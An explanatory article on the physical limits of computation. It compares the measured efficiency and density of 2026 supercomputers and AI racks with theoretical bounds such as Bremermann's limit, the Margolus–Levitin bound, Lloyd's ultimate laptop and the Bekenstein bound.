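# Physical limits of computation and how far computing density could rise above present supercomputers

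## How computing density is measured and where machines stand in 2026

The physical limits of computation are bounds that the laws of physics set for every machine that processes information. They limit how many operations per second a given amount of energy can drive, how many bits fit into a given region, and how little heat a machine can release when it erases information. Physicists have derived most of these bounds since the 1960s, from thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and relativity.

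Computing density is the number of operations a machine performs per second, or the number of bits it stores, per kilogram or per litre. Together, the bounds let us compare the density of present machines with the most that matter could achieve. A leading AI machine of 2026 performs roughly 10^17 elementary bit operations per second per kilogram. The "ultimate laptop", an imaginary one-kilogram computer that the physicist Seth Lloyd described in 2000, would perform about 5 × 10^50 per second. Nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's machine, and much of the gap may never close.

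### Units and constants

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two alternatives, written as 0 and 1. A string of n bits can take 2^n different values. Every stored bit is held as a physical state, such as the charge on a tiny capacitor or the direction of a speck of metal's magnetization. A bit operation is one change of one bit. Physicists state their bounds on computation in bit operations because changing a bit also changes the state of some piece of matter.

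Computer makers instead count FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, usually an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, which are written in a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The usual prefixes are giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18) and zetta (10^21). The labels FP64, FP16 and FP4 give the number of bits in each number. Simulations of weather or nuclear weapons generally need the accuracy of FP64, but neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers, so makers of AI chips have moved towards FP16, FP8 and now FP4.

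Energy is measured in joules, and lifting an apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is energy per unit of time, and one watt is one joule per second. A machine that delivers 50 gigaflop/s per watt therefore performs 50 billion FLOPs per joule, and its efficiency can be stated either way.

Temperature (T), in kelvins above absolute zero, measures how much energy heat gives to each microscopic motion in a material. Boltzmann's constant, k_B = 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, converts temperature to energy. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, k_B T is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, and a signal with much less energy than this is lost in thermal noise.

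Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic states a system could be in, given what an observer knows about it. For W equally likely states, it equals log₂ W in bits or k_B ln W in joules per kelvin, so one bit corresponds to k_B ln 2. A thousand-bit memory with unknown contents has 2^1000 possible states, so its entropy is a thousand bits. A litre of ordinary air has an entropy of nearly 10^24 bits because its molecules can have so many positions and speeds.

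Two more constants recur in the bounds. The reduced Planck constant, ħ = 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, sets the scale of quantum effects. Dividing an energy by ħ gives a rate, so one joule corresponds to about 10^34 per second. The speed of light, c = 3.0 × 10^8 metres per second, limits a signal to about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. It also determines the energy equivalent of mass through E = mc². A kilogram of matter is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, so bounds that count all the energy in a piece of matter are very high.

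### Converting FLOPs into bit operations

A FLOP takes many bit operations, and the number depends on the precision. A chip multiplies with logic gates, small circuits that take one or two bits and produce one. Binary long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes n² gates for n-digit numbers. Adding up the resulting rows takes roughly n² one-digit adders of about five gates each, which brings the total to about 6n² gates. An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits, so multiplying two of them takes about 17,000 gate operations. Multiplying two FP16 numbers, with 11 digits each, takes about 700, and multiplying two FP4 numbers, with two digits each, takes 24.

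The chip must then add the product to a running total, shifting one of the numbers so that their binary points align and rounding the sum. In FP64 this takes thousands more gate operations. In FP4 it takes more operations than the multiplication, because the running total needs far more than four bits. Chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as two FLOPs. Rounded to powers of ten, one FLOP therefore takes about 10^4 bit operations in FP64, 10^3 in FP16 and 10^2 in FP4.

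Each of these figures could be wrong by a factor of three or more, because real multipliers use shortcuts, many gates keep their old output from one step to the next, and the estimate leaves out the work of moving numbers to and from memory. A rough conversion is still much better than none, since comparing a machine's FLOP/s directly with a bound in bit operations would understate the machine by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, compares supercomputers, AI chips and the thermodynamic limit by operations per joule, and warns for this reason that the comparison is only qualitative.

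### The supercomputers of November 2026

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It measures their speed at solving a large system of linear equations in FP64, using a benchmark called High Performance Linpack. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, kept first place in November 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, came second with 1.809 exaflop/s.

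LineShine first appeared on the list in June, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts its power draw at about 42.2 megawatts, which gives an efficiency of 52 gigaflop/s per watt. El Capitan achieves 61, so it must draw close to 30 megawatts. The most efficient machine on the list, KAIROS at the University of Toulouse, delivers 73.28 gigaflop/s per watt but only about 3 petaflop/s in all. Günsch, in *Green500*, reports that it still led the efficiency ranking in November. Size itself seems to reduce efficiency, since TOP500 observes that small installations regularly beat larger ones built from the same parts.

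A processor is more efficient than the whole machine. *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) quotes figures of 60.3 teraflop/s at 690 watts for LineShine's LX2 processor, or 87 gigaflop/s per watt. The machine's core count implies about 45,000 of these processors, which at their rated power would draw 31 of the machine's 42 megawatts. The network and other equipment account for the rest. The benchmark also reaches only 80 percent of the processors' theoretical peak. Together, these two losses reduce efficiency from 87 to 52 gigaflop/s per watt.

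A rate in FLOP/s also means little unless the task is specified. On HPCG, a benchmark in which the processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s, one percent of its Linpack score. On a third benchmark, which allows much of the work to be done in lower precision, El Capitan moves ahead of LineShine, with 16.7 exaflop/s to 7.92. LineShine has no accelerators, the specialised chips that make low-precision arithmetic fast. American export controls kept the Shenzhen centre from using US-made accelerators (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*).

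The TOP500 list covers only a small part of the world's computing. Its 500 machines together reach 19.57 exaflop/s, 翁 reports, while the research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI hardware now in service is equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. One H100 performs about 10^15 FP16 operations per second, so the AI total is around 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is nearly 800 times the TOP500 total, but an FP16 operation takes fewer bit operations than the FP64 operations the TOP500 counts. Measured in bit operations, the ratio is closer to 80.

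### One AI rack

Density is easier to measure for a single cabinet than for a hall full of them, because the manufacturer publishes the cabinet's weight and outer dimensions. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which went into full production in 2026, combines 72 Rubin GPUs (the processors that do the AI arithmetic) and 36 CPUs in one cabinet the size of a large wardrobe.

The headline rate is 3,600 petaflop/s in FP4. NVIDIA labels this figure "sparse", meaning that it includes multiplications the hardware can skip. The dense rate, which counts only arithmetic the chip carries out in full, is the better basis for comparison with physical limits. It is 2,520 petaflop/s in FP4, 288 in FP16 and 2.4 in FP64. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the rack can also reach 14.4 petaflop/s on FP64 matrix multiplication by building each result from lower-precision steps.

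NVIDIA gives the rack's weight as roughly 4,000 pounds, or 1,800 kilograms. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists the outer dimensions of its version as 1.2 by 0.6 by 2.3 metres, a volume of 1,656 litres. The table's power figure of 227 kilowatts is the cooling capacity per rack described in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*; GIGABYTE allows for up to 240 kilowatts. The table's last row multiplies the FP4 rate by the factor of 100 bit operations per FLOP.

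| Vera Rubin NVL72, peak rates | Per second, whole rack | Per second per kilogram | Per second per litre | Per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 FLOPs (dense) | 2.5 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| FP16 FLOPs (dense) | 2.9 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| FP64 FLOPs (native) | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^10 |
| Bit operations (estimate) | 2.5 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

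The figures per kilogram and per litre nearly coincide because the rack, averaged over its whole volume, is only a little denser than water.

The FP16 rate of 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, at a thousand bit operations per FLOP, gives almost the same result, 2.9 × 10^20 bit operations per second. This agreement gives some support to the conversion, although an error of a factor of three in either direction would not be surprising. The rack performs about 200 times as many FLOPs per joule as LineShine but only about twice as many bit operations per joule, so most of the apparent gain from scientific to AI computing comes from lower-precision arithmetic. Even the factor of two overstates the rack's advantage, because its rate is a theoretical peak while LineShine's comes from a benchmark run.

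The energy figure depends on what one includes. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined dense FP4 rate of 1.4 zettaflop/s into a 100-megawatt site, which gives 1.4 × 10^13 FLOPs per joule. This allows about 180 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, less than the rack's maximum, so the chips probably could not all sustain their peak rate. Supermicro allots 5 megawatts to 1,152 GPUs and their storage, networks and cooling, which gives 8 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule. Real AI work falls well below either figure because processors wait for data and some stand idle. Sharma takes 10^12 FLOPs per joule as a reasonable value for actual use in 2026.

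Very little of the rack's mass computes. Its 1.3 million components include nearly 1,300 processor, network and memory chips, and a spine of 5,000 copper cables totalling more than two miles. A full-sized bare chip weighs between one and two grams, so the chips contain at most about two kilograms of silicon, a thousandth of the rack's mass. The rest is copper, steel, circuit board, power supplies and coolant. Per kilogram of silicon, the FP4 rate would be above 10^18 FLOP/s. A figure for computing density therefore has to state which mass it includes. The values in the table are for the complete rack, excluding the building, the outside cooling plant and the power station.

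The rack's 75 terabytes of fast memory hold 6 × 10^14 bits, a storage density of about 3.6 × 10^11 bits per litre. The 10^24 bits of entropy in the litre of air give an idea of how many distinguishable states of ordinary matter go unused, although the air isn't memory because nobody can write to it or read it.

### Physical law, technology and cost

Three kinds of limits can stop a machine from computing more, and arguments about the future of computing often go wrong by confusing them. One kind, the limits of physical law, holds for every possible device. An example is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. At 300 kelvins, it allows at most 3.48 × 10^20 erasures per joule. The rack performs about 10^15 bit operations per joule, so if each one erased a bit, the rack would be more than five orders of magnitude short of that maximum. No invention can change the limit,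 but a machine that erased fewer bits would have to release less heat.

Technological limits apply to a particular way of building computers. Silicon transistors need a certain voltage to switch reliably, copper wires lose energy in proportion to their length, and water flowing through a channel of a given width can carry away only so much heat. These limits can look absolute to the engineers who work against them, then disappear when someone replaces the material or the design. An estimate of how much further silicon can improve therefore does not apply to whatever might succeed it.

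Cost limits most machines well before physics or chip-making does. A second LineShine could be built beside the first, at another 42 megawatts, without reaching either of those limits. The November list added only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, during a boom in chip production, because buyers were spending their money on AI clusters instead. Cost also affects the design of the rack. NVIDIA designs it to run on cooling water that enters at 45°C. Colder water would remove heat from the chips faster, but at 45°C many sites can cool the water with outside air instead of compressors, and the power saved can run up to 10 percent more racks. The densities in the table therefore reflect what customers in 2026 find worth buying, and are somewhat lower than the same chips would allow if cost didn't matter.

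## The most operations per second that a given energy allows

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a maximum rate of computation for any piece of matter, whatever its design. His argument combines E = mc² with the quantum uncertainty relation between energy and time. As Bremermann read that relation, a signal lasting a time Δt has an energy that is uncertain by about h/Δt, where h = 2πħ = 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds is Planck's constant. If a bit is represented by the presence or absence of some amount of energy, that amount must exceed the uncertainty for the two states to be distinguishable, so a bit lasting Δt needs at least h/Δt. A mass m contains enough energy for mc²Δt/h such bits, or mc²/h bits per second. For one kilogram this is c²/h, about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second, which physicists call Bremermann's limit.

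Cryptographers use Bremermann's limit to judge how long a secret key has to be. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at this limit and testing one key per operation, would try all 256-bit keys in about two minutes but would need nearly 10^72 years to try all 512-bit keys.

The number has held up better than the argument for it. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd's 2000 paper on the ultimate laptop, reports several criticisms of the argument. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed in 1961 that the uncertainty relation sets no minimum time for measuring an energy. Many different states can also share one energy, so counting distinguishable energies does not give the number of distinguishable signals. The relation does limit how quickly a system can change, so later physicists asked how long a system with a given energy needs to get from one distinguishable state to another.

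### Distinguishable states

In quantum mechanics, two states are distinguishable if a single measurement can tell them apart with certainty. A vertically polarised photon always passes a vertical filter and a horizontally polarised one never does, so one filter can distinguish them. A photon polarised at 45 degrees passes half the time, and no instrument can reliably tell it from a vertically polarised one.

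Quantum mechanics represents each state by a vector of length one. The probability that a system in one state passes a test for another is the square of the overlap between their vectors, which is 1 for identical states and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal). Only orthogonal states can be told apart with certainty. A digital computer that must always distinguish a 0 from a 1 therefore has to store them as orthogonal states, so every change of a bit moves the machine to a state orthogonal to the previous one.

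### The Margolus–Levitin bound

Margolus and Levitin proved how fast such a step can be in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). Their proof starts from the fact that a system with one exact energy never changes in any observable way. Only the phase of its state vector changes, an angle that turns at a rate equal to the energy divided by ħ, and no measurement on the system can detect this. A system changes observably only if its state is a superposition of states with different energies, whose phases turn at different rates.

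The simplest case combines two levels in equal parts, the lowest level with energy zero and another with energy 2E, so that the average energy is E. Picture each level as an arrow of length one half. The overlap between the present state and the initial one is the sum of the two arrows. At the start both point the same way and the overlap is 1. The arrow of the lowest level then stays still, while the other turns at a rate of 2E/ħ. When it has made half a turn, an angle of π, the arrows cancel, the overlap is zero, and the system has reached an orthogonal state. Half a turn at this rate takes

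t = πħ/2E.

After another interval of the same length, the system returns to its initial state. It can therefore flip 2E/πħ times per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule.

No other mixture of levels is faster. In general, level n has a probability p_n and an energy E_n, and its arrow has length p_n and angle x_n = E_n t/ħ. The arrows cancel only when the averages of cos x_n and sin x_n, weighted by the probabilities, are both zero. Margolus and Levitin use an inequality that holds for every positive x:

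cos x + (2/π) sin x ≥ 1 − 2x/π.

Averaging both sides over all the levels gives zero on the left at the moment of orthogonality and 1 − 2Et/πħ on the right, because the average of the E_n is E. So t cannot be less than πħ/2E. The two sides of the inequality are equal only at x = 0 and x = π, the angles of the two arrows when they cancel in the simple case above.

An older bound, published by Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm in 1945, has the same form but uses the spread of the energy instead of its average. A system can have a small average energy and a very large spread, so the older bound alone would allow it to change arbitrarily fast. Both bounds hold, so the longer of the two minimum times applies. Heat keeps real systems from fully reaching the newer bound. Sönnerborn (2025), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit*, identifies every system that attains it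 and rules out any in which noise gives every possible state some probability.

Settling for nearly distinguishable states does not help much either. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, extend the proof to overlaps slightly above zero. By their formula, accepting an overlap of 0.1, or a one percent chance of confusing the two states, shortens the minimum time by at most 12 percent.

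### The speed of the ultimate laptop

Lloyd applies the bound to logic gates. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, and a two-level system like the one above does this in exactly the minimum time. Other gates can be just as fast, including the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two other bits are both 1 and can be used alone to build any digital circuit. A gate with average energy E therefore performs at most 2E/πħ operations per second, and adding up all the gates in a computer gives the same formula with the total energy. The ultimate laptop's one kilogram has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules, so it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Since 2/πħ equals 4/h, this is exactly four times Bremermann's limit.

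That is about 4 × 10^33 times the rate of a kilogram of the 2026 AI rack. Nearly all the rack's energy is in the mass of its particles and is not used for computing.

The energy in the bound is energy that the machine contains. Under the theorem, the machine need not use it up, and in principle the same joule could drive operations indefinitely. The bound is therefore separate from the cost of electricity and the heat that a computer releases.

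An early version of the same work has a different result. Lloyd (1999), in *Physical limits to computation*, arrives at 2.7 × 10^50 operations per second, half the published figure. The preprint treats the computer as a single system that runs through a long sequence of new states, and such a sequence takes longer per step than flipping back and forth between two. Margolus and Levitin showed that in a cycle of N mutually orthogonal states each step takes at least

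(N − 1)/N × h/2E.

For a system with average energy E above its ground state that cycles through N orthogonal states, the minimum time per step is h/4E, or πħ/2E, when N = 2. It is h/3E when N = 3 and approaches h/2E for long cycles, twice the two-state time. N orthogonal states require at least N energy levels. In the fastest cycle, the levels are evenly spaced and equally likely, so the average energy is half the highest energy, which determines the cycle's speed. At the long-cycle limit, one joule supports about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

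In the published paper, Lloyd instead counts individual gates, each of which only has to flip a bit, and assigns the slower rate to more complicated operations that pass through many states. The better figure depends on what counts as an operation, but the two differ by a factor of two, which hardly matters in a comparison that spans 33 orders of magnitude.

Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total number of operations per second. If N gates share the energy E equally, each has E/N and performs at most 2E/πħN operations per second, so together they perform at most 2E/πħ. The energy of one kilogram could run a single gate at 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, or 10^20 gates at 5.4 × 10^30 each. But a long chain of steps, each needing the result of the last, runs best with the energy concentrated in a few gates, while a task that splits into independent parts can use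 many slow ones.

Margolus and Levitin check the idea against a model gas in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid. Each hop changes two points, because it empties one and fills another. If a particle of energy δE needs at least h/δE per hop, a gas with total energy E changes at most 2E/h points per second, however many particles share the energy. An atom at rest in a state of exact energy never changes, but a moving observer sees it pass through a series of distinct positions. Those states do no computing, so Margolus and Levitin count only the energy in the computer's rest frame and exclude the energy of its overall motion.

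### Jordan's objection

The theorem limits how often a system can reach a new orthogonal state. It limits computing speed only if each operation ends in such a state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that a quantum computer need not meet this condition, and that its operations per second can then exceed any fixed multiple of its energy.

His design builds on a model of Richard Feynman's. One set of qubits (quantum bits, which can be in superpositions of 0 and 1) holds the data, and a second set acts as a clock. When the clock moves from position x − 1 to position x, the computer applies gate x to the data, and when the clock moves back, the computer undoes that gate. The forces between the qubits stay constant, and the computer needs no control pulses. Mathematically, the clock behaves like a particle moving along a line, and the computation advances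 with it.

In quantum mechanics a particle is a wave, which can be narrow or broad. A narrow wave on the clock line covers few positions, so it soon moves far enough that it no longer overlaps its earlier position, and the computer passes through many orthogonal states. Jordan makes the wave as broad as the whole computation. For a computation of G gates, he adds G idle steps before the first gate and G after the last. The wave starts on the first G idle steps, where no gate has acted, moves across the gates, and ends on the last G idle steps, where all of them have acted. The computer passes through about three orthogonal states along the way, however large G is.

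A broad, smooth wave also has very little energy, because the energy depends on how sharply the wave varies from one position to the next. In Jordan's design, as the number of gates G grows, the energy falls as 1/G², while the number of gates per second falls only as 1/G. Going from a thousand gates to a million makes the machine a thousand times slower, but it needs only a millionth of the energy, so the ratio of speed to energy rises a thousandfold. This ratio has no upper limit. The spread of the energy also falls as 1/G², so the Mandelstam–Tamm bound does not limit the number of gates per second either.

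Jordan argues that such a machine keeps its gates in order, although with so little energy the moment at which each gate acts is extremely uncertain. These uncertainties are all correlated, so the clock may be early or late as a whole, but gate 17 always follows gate 16. He calculates that with 2G idle steps at each end, a measurement finds the finished computation with a probability of at least 88 percent, even though the wave spreads. The forces involve no more than four qubits at a time, and he gives a version in which the qubits lie on a flat surface and interact only with near neighbours.

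The computer does not violate the Margolus–Levitin theorem, because it never reaches an orthogonal state sooner than the theorem allows. But it shows that the theorem does not imply a speed limit for every computer. Jordan thinks it unlikely that unlimited computing speed is possible in our universe, and he names further assumptions that might restore a limit.

One is a cap on the strength of the forces. With forces of fixed strength, the ratio of speed to energy in his machines rises as G grows, but their speed does not. Making them faster at constant energy would require forces that grow in proportion to G or G², though whether another design could avoid this is an open question. So he has not described a kilogram of matter that computes faster than Lloyd's figure, although the theorem alone no longer rules one out. His basic design also needs a clock qubit for every gate, so a longer computation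 takes more matter.

Another is a cap on how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel. If ρ is the number of qubits per unit of volume and v the signal speed, neighbouring qubits are about ρ^(-1/3) apart, and a gate that joins two of them takes at least

t ≈ ρ^(-1/3)/v.

If qubits are 10^-10 metres apart, roughly the size of an atom, a signal at the speed of light takes 3 × 10^-19 seconds to travel between neighbours. A litre would hold 10^27 such qubits and perform at most about 10^45 gates between neighbours per second. For ordinary matter, the limit from spacing and signal speed is therefore several orders of magnitude stricter than Lloyd's limit from energy. Packing the qubits much more densely would raise this limit, up to whatever maximum gravity sets on the information in a region. Jordan doubts that the formula still holds at that density, because distance may become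 unclear as a concept.

### Which computations the bound still covers

Most later work accepts Jordan's point. In their 2017 review *Quantum speed limits*, Deffner and Campbell agree that energy alone does not determine computing speed. Cottrell and Montero distinguish between classical and quantum gates. A classical gate turns one definite string of bits into another, so every step that changes anything ends in an orthogonal state, and Lloyd's bound applies. Quantum gates can change the state by only a small amount. For such gates, Cottrell and Montero know of no useful bound, and they point to examples with arbitrarily high rates. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021) describes as an open question whether there is a universal bound on the growth of complexity, the number of gates needed to produce a state.

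*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a simpler example than Jordan's. The task is to read a long string of 0s and 1s and name a number, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the count of 1s is divided by 2n. If the remainder is neither 0 nor n, both answers are correct. A classical machine has to flip at least one bit for every 1 it reads. Sinitsyn instead rotates a single qubit by 1/n of a half-turn for each 1. The qubit ends in its original direction if the remainder is 0 and in the opposite direction if it is n. These are orthogonal states, so one measurement can rule out one of the two remainders. With n = 100, each step takes a hundredth of the energy of a full flip in the same time, or a hundredth of the time at the same energy.

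The example works because nobody reads the count itself, and a single measurement of the qubit could not reveal it. Sinitsyn regards Jordan's construction as a simulation of a quantum circuit rather than a complete algorithm, and finds it unclear whether such a machine could correct its errors without losing the energy saving. Jordan lists protection against noise as an open problem. The lack of a solution seems the most serious gap in the objection, since the design relies on a very delicate state of very low energy.

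Energy still limits the speed of computers that do pass through a series of orthogonal states. In *Quantum Frequential Computing*, Woods (2024) defines power as the computer's initial energy divided by a fixed running time, and proves that the gate rate can grow at most in proportion to this power. If the system that times the gates is in a classical-like state, the rate grows only as the square root of the power. Quadrupling the power then doubles the rate at best, whereas with the timing system in a suitable quantum state, it could nearly quadruple the rate. Woods also proves that machines approaching both limits can exist in theory, but so far they are only designs on paper.

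The theorem's proof also requires the forces in the system to stay constant, but real quantum gates use pulses from external controls that vary in time. *Closed systems refuting quantum-speed-limit hypotheses* (Hörnedal and Sönnerborn, 2023) shows that for any proposed bound of the Margolus–Levitin type, some system with varying forces beats it. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound does extend to such systems. Lloyd's figure for a whole kilogram avoids the problem if the kilogram includes everything that produces the pulses, because the complete machine is then isolated and its forces are constant.

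*A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (Nasr, 2026) also helps explain why small changes need so little energy and time. It considers the average reading of an instrument instead of the full quantum state. The minimum product of energy and time needed to shift the reading grows with the square of the shift, so a shift one tenth as large can require only a hundredth of the product. Nasr adds that this bound is weak for systems of many particles because their total energy is so large, and that the speed at which influences spread between neighbours matters instead. This agrees with Jordan's suggestion that a general limit has to include distance.

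### Counting only the energy of the gates

Reilly and Lloyd (2025) argue in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that quantum computers already reach the original bound. They count only the energy of the interactions that carry out the gates. Lloyd made the same claim in 2000 about the first small quantum computers.

Measurements on a modern quantum processor are consistent with this limit. In *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, Ishida and Hasegawa (2025) repeated the quantum version of NOT up to 500,000 times in one circuit on ibm_torino, an IBM processor with superconducting qubits. They inferred from the growth in running time that each gate takes 32 nanoseconds. By the formula πħ/2t, a flip that fast needs at least 5.2 × 10^-27 joules. Typical drive energies, taken from the literature on similar devices rather than from this processor,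 are between 3.3 × 10^-27 and 3.3 × 10^-26 joules, so the gate appears to run close to the limit.

The agreement is also not very surprising, because in the simplest description of the gate, a steady drive turns a two-level system from one state to the opposite one, and this case attains the bound exactly. Any qubit flipped this way, fast or slow, will reach the limit if we count only the energy of the drive.

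Ordinary electronics does much worse, even if we count only the energy it uses to operate. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor dissipates about 10^-16 joules per operation. That much energy would permit a flip in 1.7 × 10^-18 seconds, but a transistor takes a few picoseconds, around a million times longer. They attribute the inefficiency to the millions of electrons that each gate moves. Their own figure for the transistor's capacitance implies only about 600 electrons at one volt, which is still a lot for a single bit.

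The drive energy is a tiny part of the energy a quantum computer needs. Cables and filters weaken the control signal about a millionfold between room temperature and the qubit, turning nearly all of its power into heat. If we instead count the mass energy of a one-gram chip, which is 9 × 10^13 joules, the same 32-nanosecond gate is about 40 orders of magnitude slower than the bound allows.

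## The most memory that a given mass and volume allow

The energy in a kilogram limits how often its state can change. The kilogram's memory capacity depends on the number of orthogonal states it can be in, since N such states can record log₂ N bits.

Entropy is the same logarithm, so the maximum entropy of a piece of matter, in bits, is also the most memory it could provide. The number of states depends on the level of structure being counted. In *Quantum Information and Quantum Black Holes*, Bekenstein compares an engineer, who stores data in the magnetic domains of a tape, with a chemist, who counts the states of the tape's atoms and gets a much larger number. Nuclei and the particles inside them add still more states. The physical limits on memory apply to the count at the deepest level.

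Noise may already occupy part of the maximum, so Reilly and Lloyd define usable memory as maximum entropy minus actual entropy. If a thousand-bit memory contains 400 bits' worth of unknown, random data, a reversible rearrangement can gather the randomness into about 400 positions and leave about 600 bits in a known state, ready for use. The litre of air with its 10^24 bits of entropy is already about as disordered as its energy and volume allow, so its usable memory is close to zero. Lloyd assumes that the operator of the ultimate laptop knows and controls its exact state, so its actual entropy is zero and the whole maximum is available.

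### A kilogram of radiation in a litre

An exact maximum for one kilogram in one litre would require a complete theory of matter and gravity. Lloyd makes an estimate instead. He lets the whole mass turn into energy and looks for the condition in which 9 × 10^16 joules can be arranged in the most ways. This is thermal radiation, the light that fills the inside of a hot oven. Radiation at temperature T in a volume V has the energy

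E = π²V(k_B T)⁴/15ħ³c³.

For this energy and a volume of one litre, T is 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, nearly 40 times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. The entropy of radiation is 4E/3T, which here equals 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing this by k_B ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

An average photon at this temperature has an energy of 2.7 k_B T, or 2.2 × 10^-14 joules, so the litre contains about 4 × 10^30 photons, and each accounts for roughly five bits. The litre stores 6 × 10^19 times as much as a litre of the 2026 AI rack. If the laptop's operations are spread evenly over its memory, each bit flips 2.5 × 10^19 times per second.

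The model includes only photons. Neutrinos and gravitons would add some memory, as would electron-positron pairs, which become common at about ten times this temperature. These omissions hardly matter because the entropy grows only as the fourth root of the number of particle types, so ten thousand times as many types would give ten times the memory.

Other omissions are more serious. In every process observed so far, protons and neutrons survive or change into each other, so ordinary matter does not turn into radiation. Lloyd sets this rule aside on the grounds that black holes might break it. Radiation this dense would also exert an outward pressure of about 3 × 10^19 pascals, 300 trillion times that of the atmosphere. No known wall could hold it, and without one it would escape in a nanosecond. The calculation also leaves out how anyone would write a chosen pattern into 10^30 photons.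 Lloyd compares the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion and points out that storing one bit per atom would give about 10^25 bits without converting matter into radiation.

### The Bekenstein bound

The radiation model gives the memory of one particular kind of content. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit for any content whatever. If a system has total energy E, including the energy of its mass, and fits inside a sphere of radius R, its information in bits is at most

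I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2).

A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres. If it contains one kilogram of matter, the bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about 75 billion times Lloyd's figure.

The idea came from the study of black holes, regions where gravity is so strong that light cannot escape. If a black hole had no entropy, anyone could destroy entropy by throwing a hot object into one, violating the second law of thermodynamics. Bekenstein therefore proposed that a black hole has an entropy proportional to its surface area. Stephen Hawking then calculated that black holes have a temperature and slowly radiate their energy away.

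Bekenstein derives the bound from there with a simple argument. An object of energy E and radius R falls into a black hole from far away, starting at a distance chosen so that the hole radiates exactly the energy E during the fall. When the object arrives, the hole returns to its original mass and therefore its original entropy. The object's entropy is now hidden, and only the entropy of the new radiation, roughly 1.5 E/T where T is the hole's temperature, can compensate for it. Since total entropy cannot fall, the object's entropy cannot have exceeded that amount. Smaller holes are hotter and so give a stricter limit, but the hole must be a few times larger than the object for the object to fall in whole. Since a hole's temperature is inversely proportional to its radius, the limit is proportional to RE/ħc. The coefficient from this argument is larger than the bound's 2π, by a factor of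 less than 100. Bekenstein first obtained 2π by imagining the object lowered slowly to the edge of the hole, an argument that other physicists disputed for years.

The 75-billionfold gap between this bound and the radiation model comes from the energy needed to make states distinguishable. The longest light waves that fit into the litre need the least energy, about ħc/R, or 5 × 10^-25 joules per photon. The kilogram's energy could produce nearly 2 × 10^41 of these photons, and the bound amounts to about nine bits for each. But only a handful of different long waves fit into a litre, and photons in the same wave are identical, so adding more creates few new states. A large memory needs many different waves, and these are short and need more energy per photon. The laptop's average photon has 40 billion times as much energy as a photon of the longest waves. *The Bekenstein Bound* (Page, 2018)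 gives the general rule that the entropy of radiation grows as the 3/4 power of RE, while the bound grows in direct proportion to RE. The gap therefore widens for larger and heavier machines.

Physicists have argued for decades about whether the bound is true. One of Page's counterexamples is a sphere divided into n thin shells by perfectly conducting walls. Each shell has its own set of light waves, so a photon can be in any of 3n states. Its entropy, ln 3n, grows with n while its energy stays the same. Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, answers that the walls are part of the system. They can reflect light only if they contain charged particles, and the mass of these particles raises the bound, 2πRE/ħc, above 2n⁴, which is far more than the photon's entropy. He limits the bound to complete, isolated systems with weak gravity.

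Page objects that the radius of a complete system is hard to define, since quantum fields have no sharp edge. Under one careful definition he finds states that break the bound, but only where 2πRE/ħc is less than about 0.0001. For the ultimate laptop this quantity is 10^42, and he expects the bound to hold easily at such large values, so the exceptions seem irrelevant to computers.

Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008). He uses relative entropy, which measures how well someone confined to a region can tell its contents from empty space. It equals an energy term minus the entropy that the contents add to that of the vacuum. Relative entropy is never negative, so the added entropy cannot exceed the energy term, which takes the place of 2πRE/ħc. Adding new types of particles does not get around the bound, because in Casini's example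 the entropy levels off as the number of types rises. However, his energy term has Bekenstein's simple form only in special cases. In *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT* (2024), Longo proves a related inequality for a ball and notes that the original bound still lacks a complete, rigorous derivation.

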